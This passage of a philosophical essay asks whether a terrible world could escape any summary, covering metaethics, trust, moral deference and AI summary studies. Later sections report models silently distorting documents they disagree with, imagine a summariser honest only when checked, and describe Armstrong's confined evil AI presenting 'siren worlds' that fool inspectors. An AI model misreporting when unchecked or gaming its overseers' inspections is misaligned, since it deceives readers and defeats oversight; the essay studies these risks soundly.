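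If a world's inhabitants are content, they have no complaints to report, so we have to supply all the grounds for calling it terrible. This is easy for *Brave New World*. Any reader of the novel can explain that its people are happy because their society suppresses individuality and feeds them shallow pleasures. The commenter doubted that this makes it a hellworld, since living there wouldn't be a fate worse than death for someone who had absorbed its norms, and rated it as a slightly good world that could have been much better. That seems right on any standard that gives happiness much weight. A value function that gives individuality lexical priority could still rank it near the bottom.

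The commenter also noticed that the transition to W might be terrible. If people like us had to live through it, many would suffer from being forced to adapt, and the world would be a hellworld for them at least. A summary of W should therefore cover how W came about, which it must do anyway if a world includes its whole history. The hardest case is one where nobody is forced, but people drift over several generations into liking something that we would find appalling. Each generation is content with its own values, and by the end everyone who would have objected is dead. Whether W is then a hellworld depends on whether "our values" means the values we have now or the ones that the drift produces, and A can't settle that by looking more closely at W.

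### If judgement makes the facts

The hypothesis looks very different depending on what makes a world good or bad, a question set aside so far. On *response-dependent* views, value depends on how certain judges would react under good conditions. Suikkanen's *Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics* gives these views a general form, on which an action has a moral property if and only if a subject S, in circumstances C, would have a reaction R to it. *Constructivist* views fit the same form. On such views, a world W is terrible if, and because, suitably placed judges would condemn it.

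This guarantees that there are no indescribable hellworlds only if the judges are enough like us. Suikkanen distinguishes views that idealise the judges heavily, making them fully informed, fully rational and impartial, from views that idealise them only so far as we can always know what they would say. If modestly idealised judges determine whether a world is bad, a hellworld whose badness nobody could ever learn is ruled out by definition. If the judges are heavily idealised, they might condemn W for reasons we could never follow, although an informant could still report that they condemn it.

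Suikkanen also argues that we can't always know even the facts that depend on us, adapting an argument that Timothy Williamson first applied to feelings such as being cold. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a park. He may look away for one second, but not for 300. Suppose that whenever it is permissible to look away for some length of time, we can know that it is. Suppose also that we know this for n seconds only if n + 1 seconds is permissible too. If n + 1 seconds were not permissible, we would have been just as inclined to approve of it and would have been wrong, so we would have been right about n only by luck. Since one second is permissible, it follows that two seconds is, then three, and eventually 300, which contradicts the assumption that 300 is too long. Suikkanen thinks the best response is to accept that some diversions are permissible although we can't know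 that they are. Critics of the argument prefer to reject the step from n to n + 1.

The same reasoning applies to a long series of worlds that starts with an obvious hellworld, with each world containing slightly less suffering than the one before. If the argument is sound, at least one world in the series is a hellworld that we can't know to be one. But the argument guarantees this only for worlds right at the line between hellworlds and other worlds, where it hardly matters which side a world falls on. Steiner's remark about hard choices fits these cases well. A summary with a stated margin of error would cover them, and an informant who can distinguish worlds more finely than we can might be able to say exactly where the line is.

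There may be no exact line. Suikkanen describes a view on which a claim is true if all the modestly idealised judges accept it, false if they all reject it, and neither if they disagree. If they disagree about W, then W has no hidden badness for A to reveal, and the most A can usefully report is their disagreement.

### Why idealise the judge?

Armstrong's procedures and Steiner's tools both improve our present judgement before using it to settle anything. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies this if judgement makes the facts. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a failing watch may get it wrong. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and we would lose this reason to charge it. Similarly, giving judges more information and better conditions makes sense if they are trying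 to detect a value that is there anyway. If their reactions create the value, the usual reason for improving their judgement disappears.

Dropping the improvements in response would be disastrous, because the world might then be whatever it seemed to its judges, and a hellworld that fooled everyone would be a good world. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes the related complaint that if disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, you can't be mistaken, reflection is pointless, and there is no moral progress. That is a strong reason to want a theory that idealises, but it doesn't yet explain why a theory on which our reactions make the facts should prefer some reactions to others. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a rejoinder to Sobel, Enoch again observes that philosophers who hold such theories rarely let all our actual responses count.

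Sobel's case of the woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart suggests a better reply. She wants a happy marriage to the man she takes him to be, but she can't have that marriage. Telling her the truth directs her own judgement at the marriage she would actually get, rather than replacing it with a superior judgement. Readers of a summary are in her position, since they want to judge W and not a false picture of it. The idealisation then comes from the judge's own aim. Dorsey also holds that subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for them, fundamentally requires some idealisation, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

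Colour is another model, and Suikkanen notes that response-dependent views borrow from theories of colour. A tomato is red if it looks red to normal viewers in normal light. Mentioning normal light only specifies which of the viewers' responses count, and doesn't presuppose a redness that exists apart from viewers.

These replies justify less than extrapolation needs. They justify correcting the reader's factual mistakes and insisting on decent conditions for judging, but they don't obviously justify making the reader much cleverer, or substituting the opinions of people who have grown up together for another thousand years. This limit favours the hypothesis, because a judge who differs from the reader mainly in knowing the facts will condemn W for reasons that the reader could share on hearing those facts, if there aren't too many to take in. As the procedure takes the judge further from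 the reader, Enoch's question gets harder to answer, and we have less reason to think that the reader could ever see what the judge sees.

### If the facts don't depend on us

*Robust realists*, including Enoch, think that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or would think. Armstrong's argument doesn't address their view, because it is about worlds that are bad by our values. A realist can accept every step of it and still ask whether a world might be truly terrible even though no procedure that starts from our values would condemn it.

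It isn't obvious why a world couldn't be terrible without our being able to show it. *Ethics* (2025) notes that nobody finds it paradoxical that the truth about the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, might lie beyond our grasp, yet many people find it strange that the true moral principles might. Anyone who thinks that morality depends on us can easily explain this difference, but a realist has to explain it while holding that moral truth is independent of what we think. The philosopher Sarah McGrath seems willing to accept that there is no such difference. *Moral Knowledge* (Phillips 2020), a review of McGrath's book of the same name, quotes her working hypothesis that our efforts to gain moral knowledge can fail in all the ways that our efforts to gain ordinary empirical knowledge can.

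Realists need not expect hidden hells. Williamson argues in *Unexceptional moral knowledge* that if there are moral truths, we know some of them, and that none of the main theories of knowledge requires moral facts to cause our beliefs about them. If we know that torture is bad, we can recognise many hellworlds as soon as someone tells us what is in them. But we could know some moral truths and still never be able to learn others. Enoch's paper on idealisation also leaves room for a view on which our responses necessarily match independent moral facts. That would rule out indescribable hellworlds even for a realist, but the view needs an explanation of why the two always match. Enoch (2010) accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that realists must explain how we have any access to moral truths at all.

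Realism also casts doubt on the claim that A can at least state that W is terrible. On Armstrong's view, an informant who knows everything about W and everything about us can work out whether W is good. But if moral facts are independent of both W and us, A could know where every particle in W is and what every inhabitant feels, report all of it honestly, and still be wrong about whether W is good.

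## What it takes to trust a summariser

An informant who knows that W is a hellworld and calls it pleasant does something worse than one who reports every fact about W honestly but misjudges its value. Unless a summary comes from Armstrong's A, its readers need some reason to believe the writer. Philosophers disagree about whether that reason has to concern the writer's character or whether it is enough that the summary is probably right.

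### Disappointment and betrayal

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust is more than reliance, because "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. They relied on his habits, whereas to trust someone, in Baier's view, is to rely on their goodwill.

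According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers follow Richard Holton, who holds that to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will. A reader who chooses one world over another because of two summaries is therefore relying on both, even if they have doubts. Holton thinks trust adds a readiness to feel betrayed, which comes with treating someone as a person who is responsible for what they do.

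Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest rather than on goodwill, as Baier does. On his account, I trust you when I expect you to count my interests among your own because you want our relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him well, but only so that he can keep daydreaming about them. He serves only the interests they would notice him neglecting. The objection is even stronger when the person being trusted summarises worlds. Readers will never visit W, so wanting to keep them as readers gives a summariser no selfish reason to describe W accurately.

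On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. If you live on the leftovers, you merely rely on the colleague, but if the two of you have been planning tomorrow's meal together, you can reasonably feel betrayed when there isn't one. Similarly, a historian may rely on a farmer's diary for the weather in 1740, though the farmer promised the historian nothing. Someone who hands over a summary of W has committed to writing nothing false, but it may be unclear whether they have also committed to including everything that affects W's value.

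Andrew Kirton objects that we sometimes trust people to break their commitments. After his ship sank, a sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men were struggling in the water. The rescuers saved the officers first, and the sailor felt betrayed. A reader could be in a similar position if the summariser worked for the builders of W and was sworn to secrecy.

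*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that philosophers have overlooked the words "or at least let down" in Baier's remark. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down when the ball goes in there, but hardly betrayed. On this view, betrayal belongs to relationships that depend on loyalty, and trust in experts usually doesn't. A summariser who makes an honest mistake likewise seems to let the reader down without betraying them. But a summariser who claimed to act for the reader while secretly working for W's builders would betray that reader.

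### Checking leaves less to trust

Trust involves accepting some risk, so you can't remove the risk and still trust. If you trust a friend to drive straight home and then secretly follow the car, you no longer seem to trust them. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected. But some precautions don't undermine trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that parents who buy extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trust the teenager to drive it.

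A reader who confirms every step of a certificate therefore relies on the summariser to supply it, but doesn't need to trust them about what it shows. That is no loss for someone who only wants to know about W. But most checks are partial. If an inspector visits 1,000 of the million towns, chosen at random, the chance of reaching any of the 100 hidden ones is just under 10%. A reader who then accepts the whole report is trusting the summariser about the other 999,000 towns.

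Kelsall argues that checking is compatible with trust, because he thinks trust is a belief about what someone would do if one relied on them. Sarah thinks that Tom and Anna would be equally good cat sitters, and asks Tom because he lives nearer. She seems to trust Anna too, though she isn't relying on her. Similarly, a regulator that has to treat three organisations alike may supervise them all closely because it distrusts one, even though it trusts the other two. Philip Pettit and Onora O'Neill take the opposite view of such cases. Kelsall's examples show that checking people needn't express distrust. But whatever the regulator thinks of the honest organisations' character, the inspection is now among its grounds for accepting their latest accounts, and a reader of summaries is looking for grounds to accept what they say.

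### Whether the motive matters

On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, there is no deep difference between trust and reliance. We trust people when we think the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their reasons for doing what we want. Critics reply that this can't explain why only trust can be betrayed. But a reader who wants to know whether W is a hellworld may not need that explanation, since an accurate report is equally useful whether its author is kind or spiteful. Paul Faulkner accommodates both views by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other person will do what we rely on them to do. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought to do it and will do it because they ought to.

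The risk-assessment view is right about what the reader needs, but motives still matter because they are evidence of what someone will do in cases unlike any the reader has seen. Margaret Urban Walker counts "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives a trustworthy person can have. That fear may keep an accountant honest about books an auditor could check, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest about a world that no one will inspect. Someone who cares about the reader, or about the truth, has the same reason to be accurate in both cases. So readers who can't check a summary should ask about the summariser's motives, even if they care only about how likely the summary is to be accurate.

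Jones wrote that we can rely on machinery, but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Readers of an AI's summary can leave open whether the AI is an agent in her sense. They still need to know whether its reports get worse when nobody can check them.

### Competence and willingness

Philosophers mostly agree that a trustworthy person must be both competent and willing to do what we trust them to do, though they disagree about motives. They also agree that we usually trust people with particular tasks. To report on W's value, the summariser has to find the hidden towns, know how bad life in them is, and apply the reader's standard or, if robust realists are right, know the moral facts. Someone might be excellent at finding the towns but a poor judge of what their inhabitants' lives are worth. Willingness means reporting what one has found even when it is unwelcome.

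Doubts about competence and willingness affect good and bad news differently. Suppose half of the worlds under consideration are bad, and the reader is 90% sure that the summariser is honest. An honest summariser gets the verdict right 95% of the time, and a dishonest one calls every world good. If the verdict on W is "bad", the reader can be 95% confident in it, because only an honest summariser would have given it. If the verdict is "good", the chance that W is nevertheless bad is

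(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1) = 0.145 / 1.1 ≈ 13%.

More than two-thirds of this risk comes from possible dishonesty. Even if the summariser never made mistakes, the risk would still be about 9% unless the reader became surer of their honesty. If the dishonest summariser wanted to discredit W instead, the reader would have to be more suspicious of bad news.

### Taking over a moral verdict

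In *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, Brick quotes an example from Guy Fletcher. You are on holiday with tickets to a boxing match, and a reliable friend tells you which street the stadium is on. You believe her and set off. Then she tells you that watching boxing is morally wrong, and you believe that too and go back to your hotel. The second belief seems odder than the first, although both come from the same friend.

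Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, explains that philosophers worry mainly about *pure* moral deference, which is relying on someone else's moral judgement. Deference is *impure* when one accepts a moral view only because the other person knows many more of the non-moral facts. Readers can find out which kind a summary requires by imagining that they already know every non-moral fact the summariser knows about W. If they would still need the summariser's verdict, their deference is at least partly pure. As Fileva says, nobody objects to letting a friend work out the tip, so needing help with arithmetic doesn't make their deference pure.

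| Summary | What the reader takes on the summariser's word | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the hidden towns and the conditions in them | Facts | Impure |
| "By your standard, W is worth −1,000,100" | Facts and arithmetic | Impure |
| Verdicts under several plausible standards | Facts, arithmetic and the choice of standards | Impure within each row, pure in the choice of rows |
| An index with built-in trade-offs, such as the HDI | Facts and how much each good matters | Partly pure, unless the reader already accepts the trade-offs |
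| "W is terrible", with no standard named | Everything | Unclear |

The last row is the most awkward, because the reader can't tell how much of the verdict comes from facts about W and how much from the summariser's own moral views.

### The case against pure deference

Alison Hills's standard example is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Rather than think about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts it. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She can't explain it to anyone or work out whether the same reasons apply to wearing leather. Readers of summaries would have the same practical problem. If they accept that W is terrible without understanding why, they can't say whether W would be acceptable with one thing changed, or whether another world has the same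 fault.

Robert Hopkins suggests that we may be able to get moral knowledge from testimony but not be entitled to use it. On his view, people are entitled to hold a moral belief only if they grasp the moral grounds for it themselves. Sarah McGrath argues that this unease about moral deference raises a puzzle for moral realists. If there were deep and unobvious moral facts, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to geographers. Yet it does seem stranger, and if realists can't explain why, that counts against the idea that a summariser could be an expert on value itself, as opposed to the facts about W or the reader's own standard.

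Brick's experiments suggest that the unease is widespread, at least in the United States. In the first, 451 people read about Eleanor and rated their feelings towards her on a five-point scale. She averaged 3.60 when she thought the question through and 2.86 when she deferred to her friend. The second experiment, with about 900 people and a seven-point scale, added versions in which Eleanor's question was how best to cook meat. Deferring lowered her average rating from 4.81 to 4.11 on the moral question, but on the cooking question it was 4.94 either way. People also thought Eleanor was less true to herself when she deferred on the moral question, which partly explained the lower ratings.

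These results are about what people think of Eleanor, and she might still be more likely to be right if she defers. The demand to be true to oneself, like Paul's demand for authenticity, also fits personal choices better than judgements about worlds.

Fileva objects to the argument from understanding because people often rely on their own moral intuitions without understanding them. Many people judge two versions of the trolley problem differently and can't say why, yet few philosophers think they should ignore their intuitions. So a lack of understanding can't be the only problem with deference. It is still a good reason to ask a summariser to give grounds for its verdict.

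### The case for it

Enoch argues that the risk to other people matters most. Suppose you have to decide whether to support a war, and you know someone whose moral judgement about wars is more reliable than yours. If you insist on your own judgement, you increase the chance of supporting a grave injustice, and its victims gain nothing from your having thought for yourself. The stakes are even higher in choosing between worlds, so the argument is stronger there.

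Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people take moral advice all the time. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents to pay more towards their wedding, because their own interests might bias them. In another, Anna can't always tell whether her emails are rude, so she asks someone with a finer sense of it. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing many of them. When taking moral advice seems troubling, she thinks something else explains why. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing, in her view, because he doesn't already know the answer.

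In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) argues that moral deference needs no excuse. Even if all adults had the same capacity for moral knowledge, some would have developed it further. Children should defer to their elders, and the difference between them doesn't vanish the day the children become adults. Some reply that moral truths must be equally accessible to everyone. Sreenivasan answers that equal access would be a giant coincidence unless morality were "bent to fit" human abilities, which is hard to reconcile with its being objective. In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) adds that all the major theories of how testimony justifies belief support treating moral and non-moral testimony alike.

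Fileva defends a moderate pessimism on which pure deference needs a special reason but is often acceptable when there is one. That seems fair for single choices, and preventing a hellworld is a very strong reason. But the optimists' examples assume that we know the adviser is reliable. Sreenivasan imagines someone who is unsure whether generosity requires him to pay for a poor cousin's hotel and asks his friend Gina, a known model of generosity. Sreenivasan admits he has simply stipulated that Gina is known to be one.

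### Finding someone to believe

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between people who claim to be experts. They are the arguments each side gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Arguments are of limited use to a reader who can't check their premises. Such a reader can notice who answers objections and who avoids them, but may just be picking the better debater. Agreement from other experts helps only if they judged for themselves. Appraisals include degrees and professional certificates, and Fileva observes that nobody awards these for moral expertise. She thinks, though, that all we need is someone more reliable than we are. Evidence about interests is more promising, because readers can often find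 out who pays a summariser even if they can't learn anything about W.

Track records work well when later events show whether someone was right. In Goldman's example, a layperson can't follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether an eclipse happens at the predicted time. Nothing comparable confirms a moral verdict, and in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007) Michael Cholbi argues that this makes moral experts impossible for others to identify. To know whether an adviser answers hard moral questions correctly, you would already have to know the answers, so you wouldn't need the adviser.

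Cholbi underestimates how often people can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. Anna may take her friend's word that an email was rude and later see why. If this keeps happening, she has evidence that her friend is a good judge of rudeness. A reader could learn in the same way that a summariser has good moral judgement on familiar questions. This method can't help with something like K, the relation between minds that only our distant descendants would condemn, because the reader would have to become like those descendants to see that the verdict was right.

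### How faithful AI summaries are

AI summarisers have the best-studied track records, because researchers can compare their summaries with the original documents. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) call human judgement the gold standard for this comparison, but warn that it varies from person to person.

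*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) paired 292 discharge summaries by doctors at a Dutch hospital with summaries of the same cases by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary was the AI's. The median total for completeness, correctness and conciseness was 14 out of 15 for both kinds. Yet the clinicians agreed that they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use, compared with only 85.3% of the AI's. The AI's summaries were less complete but more concise, and in the total the greater conciseness made up for the lower completeness, much as a high income could make up for a short life in the old HDI.

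In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had 31 clinicians check 30 summaries item by item. The clinicians accepted 78% of the content items as correct and complete. Missing information was the most common error, and the medication sections were the worst. Nearly 70% of the overall ratings were still "good" or "very good".

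The clinicians often disagreed about individual items. The median agreement between two of them was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Another measure of reliability was 0.945, but partly because almost everyone said yes to the easy questions about layout. Mehri and colleagues' raters reached 0.87 for total scores, on a different scale. So people seem to agree more readily about a summary's general quality than about what is wrong with it.

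A good general impression can hide a serious error. A summary usually counts as faithful only if every sentence in it is, but *Averaging Bias* found that human ratings in four collections tended to follow the average faithfulness of the sentences instead. In the four collections, 2%, 7%, 14% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful contained a sentence that all five of the paper's AI judges flagged. A person then reread 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. In a summary of the million towns, the false sentence might be the one about the hidden 100.

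Other studies identify typical errors. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. Three of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 on a scale where 3 was fully faithful, though a single annotator did all the scoring. An AI can also report a fact correctly and invent the reason for it. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control, when the dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the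 lower one.

Whether people summarise better than models depends on what counts as an error. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, raters compared human-written summaries with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing who had written them. They ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. The human summaries did better on coverage and faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude did better on coherence, so a reader who went by fluency might choose the less faithful summary.

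By contrast, *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* found that the rate of unsupported statements was 40.6% in plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% in scientific summaries by AI. The summaries came from different datasets, and the human writers had probably added explanations for lay readers, which an automated check counts as unsupported. When *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* checked claims against outside sources, the human summaries scored better.

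All of these could be failures of competence. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to unwillingness. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in their main claim, which a model would accept in one version and reject in the other. The task was to summarise the document, whether or not its claim was true. The models were almost always faithful to the version they accepted, so they could do the task. Every aligned model was less faithful to the version it rejected, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

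Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and was faithful to 66.7% of the documents it disagreed with. It often refused outright on safety-related topics, but a reader can at least see a refusal. A version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the document's claim without warning in 46.9% of such cases, up from 6.2% before a stage of training that taught it to prefer some answers to others. When asked directly for a summary, all the models were faithful at least 86.6% of the time on moral, historical and political topics where they had no firm view. But an AI with a firm view about how people should live might misreport a world whose inhabitants live differently.

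### From documents to worlds

Newer models have already replaced most of those in these studies, and later models may do much better. Suppose careful checking finds no errors in 1,000 document summaries written by one summariser. By a standard rule of thumb, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on documents of that kind is below about 0.3%. This inference holds only if the next task resembles the earlier ones.

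Summarising W takes more competence than summarising a document. Zahraei and colleagues' documents averaged 264 words, and the models were given the whole text, whereas someone summarising W first has to find out what it contains. Documents also have no value like V to preserve, so even a perfect record of summarising them is little evidence of whether the summariser would judge the hidden towns correctly.

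The record is even weaker evidence that the summariser is willing to be honest. A summariser that is always honest and one that is honest only when someone could check would both have a perfect record on readable documents, so the record can't show which kind it is. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion that it was the second kind should still have that suspicion after a million flawless summaries. In the earlier calculation, that much doubt left a risk of about 9% even when the summariser made no mistakes.

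Surprise inspections can reduce the suspicion. If a reader visits some towns without warning, a summariser who is honest only about places someone might visit has to be honest about every town within reach. But this tests honesty only where an inspection is possible, and a summariser who knows that nobody can reach W knows that nobody can check its report on W.

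## How a true summary can mislead

Even if readers could stop a summariser from writing anything false, it could still write "99.99 per cent of the towns flourish" about the million towns. This is accurate if pleasant towns count as flourishing, but it is not enough to judge the world's value. It would be just as true if the other 100 towns were worth only −1 each, and the world would then be worth +999,800 instead of −1,000,100.

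More detail doesn't necessarily help, because the summariser could add a true page about each of 10,000 pleasant towns and the summary would still fit both worlds. A rule against false statements lets the summariser choose which true statements to include. Someone who also chooses which world to describe, or which tests to run on it, has even more freedom.

### An honest informant who picks the worlds

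*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014) imagines a superintelligent AI that is evil and has hidden this. People have confined it so that it can only design future worlds and present them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve of a world, its plan goes ahead. The confinement works, so the AI does this honestly and can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to present.

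It would present a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides great evils. This is possible because the inspectors' criteria are much simpler than a universe. Armstrong counts as criteria everything the inspectors bring to the task, including their values, their ways of looking around, the measures they use to summarise what they find, and any clever schemes for uncovering the truth. A universe can satisfy all of these and still have enormous room for misery. The exception would be criteria that perfectly captured what makes a world good, but anyone who had those would already have solved the hardest part of the problem.

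Suppose the inspectors have a fixed list of 10,000 towns to visit and will investigate anything odd they notice. The AI can make those towns delightful, make sure nothing in them looks odd, and put the miserable towns elsewhere. It would be harder for the AI to prepare for inspectors who chose towns at random.

Armstrong didn't think cleverness would protect anyone from being misled. He could imagine falling for a world that looked wrong at first but hinted at something more. As he looked deeper, he would seem to learn what goodness was, and each of his doubts would end up seeming to confirm the world's value. The AI would be deliberately exploiting the fact that a long account can change its reader's values.

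### Searching without a designer

The argument holds even without the evil AI. If an AI could design a siren world, then siren worlds are possible, and anyone who searched all possible worlds for the one that looked best on inspection would eventually find some siren worlds.

Such a search would also find what Armstrong calls *marketing worlds*, which look as good as possible. Anything bad about them is a by-product, whereas a siren world combines great evils with the means of hiding them. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for an inspector's approval. One has happy people whom it leaves free, and the other has puppets that no outsider can distinguish from free people. The puppets can do whatever the free people do, and can also smile when free people would be tired or quarrelling, so they can score at least as well on anything the inspector measures.

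Adding more filters changes the target of the search without making goodness the target, because each filter becomes another inspection criterion. If readers require a world to do well on a summary, then pass an automatic check, and then survive a short visit by a person, Armstrong argues that the search will find worlds that pass the summary and the check and seduce the visitor.

A check can still be useful if it isn't part of the search. Suppose a check catches 99% of deceptive worlds and misses the other 1% at random. If readers apply it once, to a deceptive world, it has a 1% chance of failing. But if they ask for another world after every rejection, the check becomes part of the search. If all the worlds on offer are deceptive, the chance that at least one of the first 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

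### How far to search

Suppose a fraction p of the candidate worlds is deceptive, meaning either siren or marketing worlds. A search through N worlds drawn at random will include about Np deceptive ones, and the chance of including at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. A single deceptive world is enough to spoil the search, because deceptive worlds get the highest scores.

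Armstrong argues that even if good worlds outnumber deceptive ones, this doesn't protect us if we always choose the top scorer. He agrees that deceptive worlds are rare, because being happy is easier than being miserable and pretending to be happy, and a siren world needs extra machinery to conceal its misery. A commenter added that an AI trying to seduce us would need more complicated goals than one that simply cared about our values.

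In the discussion he supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. The table applies those figures to searches of three sizes.

| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Deceptive worlds expected | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁸ | 0.01 | 10⁻²² | A poor world |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | An acceptable world |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | 100 | A deceptive world |

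In the largest search, acceptable worlds outnumber deceptive ones by 10²⁰ to one, and a deceptive world still wins. Armstrong therefore recommends searching less.

Since nobody could search 10¹⁰² worlds, he also gives a more practical version. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on or which charities to support. The decisions lead to 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible worlds. These should be more promising than worlds drawn at random, because people would choose decisions they thought important. If one world in a billion is deceptive, a search through all of them has about a 3% chance of finding one. If one in a million is deceptive, the search should find about 34.

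The method is therefore safe only if p is very small, and nobody knows what p is. Armstrong adds that it also requires that none of the 25 AIs be trying to produce worlds that pass inspection. One commenter pointed out that an AI whose makers had nearly succeeded in making it friendly might produce worlds that looked like siren or marketing worlds, and that such near misses are more likely than successes. Armstrong called this an interesting thought.

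Another commenter imagined that one of the decisions is whether to buy shares in a small AI company. If someone buys them, the company will build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI will exist only if the inspectors approve of a world that contains it, so it has a reason to make its world look good to them. If buying the shares always leads to this AI, this seemingly harmless decision puts it in half of the worlds (16,777,216) and raises p to one half.

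Armstrong's other proposal is to set a standard and choose at random among the worlds that meet it. He later preferred a reader's suggestion to take the first acceptable world found. Suppose that a fraction q of all worlds is good and meets the standard, and that the deceptive ones meet it too. If no others do, the chance of choosing a deceptive world is p/(p + q), or about one in 10²⁰ with the figures in the table. A very high score no longer gives a world any advantage, so deceptive worlds are chosen only in proportion to their number. But if near misses are common, that number may be large. Taking the first acceptable world also fails against the evil AI of the original story, which would present a siren world first. Armstrong conceded that, with such an AI, this rule would probably get us into more trouble than looking for the best world.

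### Whether looking better means being worse

One commenter accepted that the top-scoring world is unlikely to be the best one, but saw no reason why it should be worse than an average world that meets the standard. If the inspectors' score is our best estimate of a world's value, the top-scoring world is still our best choice.

Armstrong replied that a world has limited resources, so the world with the most bananas will probably have no apples. Another commenter thought this ignored how closely the things we value are connected. The commenter argued that a car designed to be fast and efficient will also be fairly aerodynamic, even if nobody asks for that, and that a society with little poverty and good education will probably have few unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong answered that a marketing world gives up real liberty wherever doing so improves the appearance of liberty.

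A simple model shows that both sides are right about some cases. Suppose a world has 100 units of effort to divide between being good and looking good. Each unit that goes into being good adds 1 to both its value and its score, while units that go into appearances add only to its score. If each unit of appearances adds 2, the top-scoring world puts everything into appearances and is worth 0, while a world that divides its effort at random is worth 50 on average. If each unit of appearances adds only 0.5, the top-scoring world puts nothing into them and is worth 100. The dispute is therefore about whether faking raises the score more per unit of effort than being good does. It doesn't for a car on a test track, but it may well for a world full of puppets. An imperfect check can help a great deal if it makes faking the less efficient way to raise the score.

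Another commenter suggested that real improvements get harder as a world approaches perfection, while exploiting the inspectors' biases stays about equally easy. A powerful search would then improve the world up to a point, and after that improve only how it looks to the inspectors. The commenter noted that the result might still be very good, though not nearly as good as the best world.

Someone else proposed measuring the problem by giving the search only half of our criteria and checking how often the winning worlds also satisfied the other half. This would show whether the things we forget to ask for tend to come with the things we remember, provided the forgotten things resemble the criteria we held back. In a later exchange, a reader asked Armstrong whether the lesson was to model our uncertainty about our own values carefully, rather than to avoid optimising. He largely agreed, but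 thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

Anyone reading a summary of W should ask how W was chosen. A favorable summary is much better evidence that W is good if W was picked at random than if it was picked from billions of worlds because its summary was the most favorable.

### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have studied a simpler problem, in which there is only one thing to describe and an interested party knows more about it than the reader does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes two extremes in this research, one where the informed party can withhold information but can't lie, and one where it can tell any lie without penalty.

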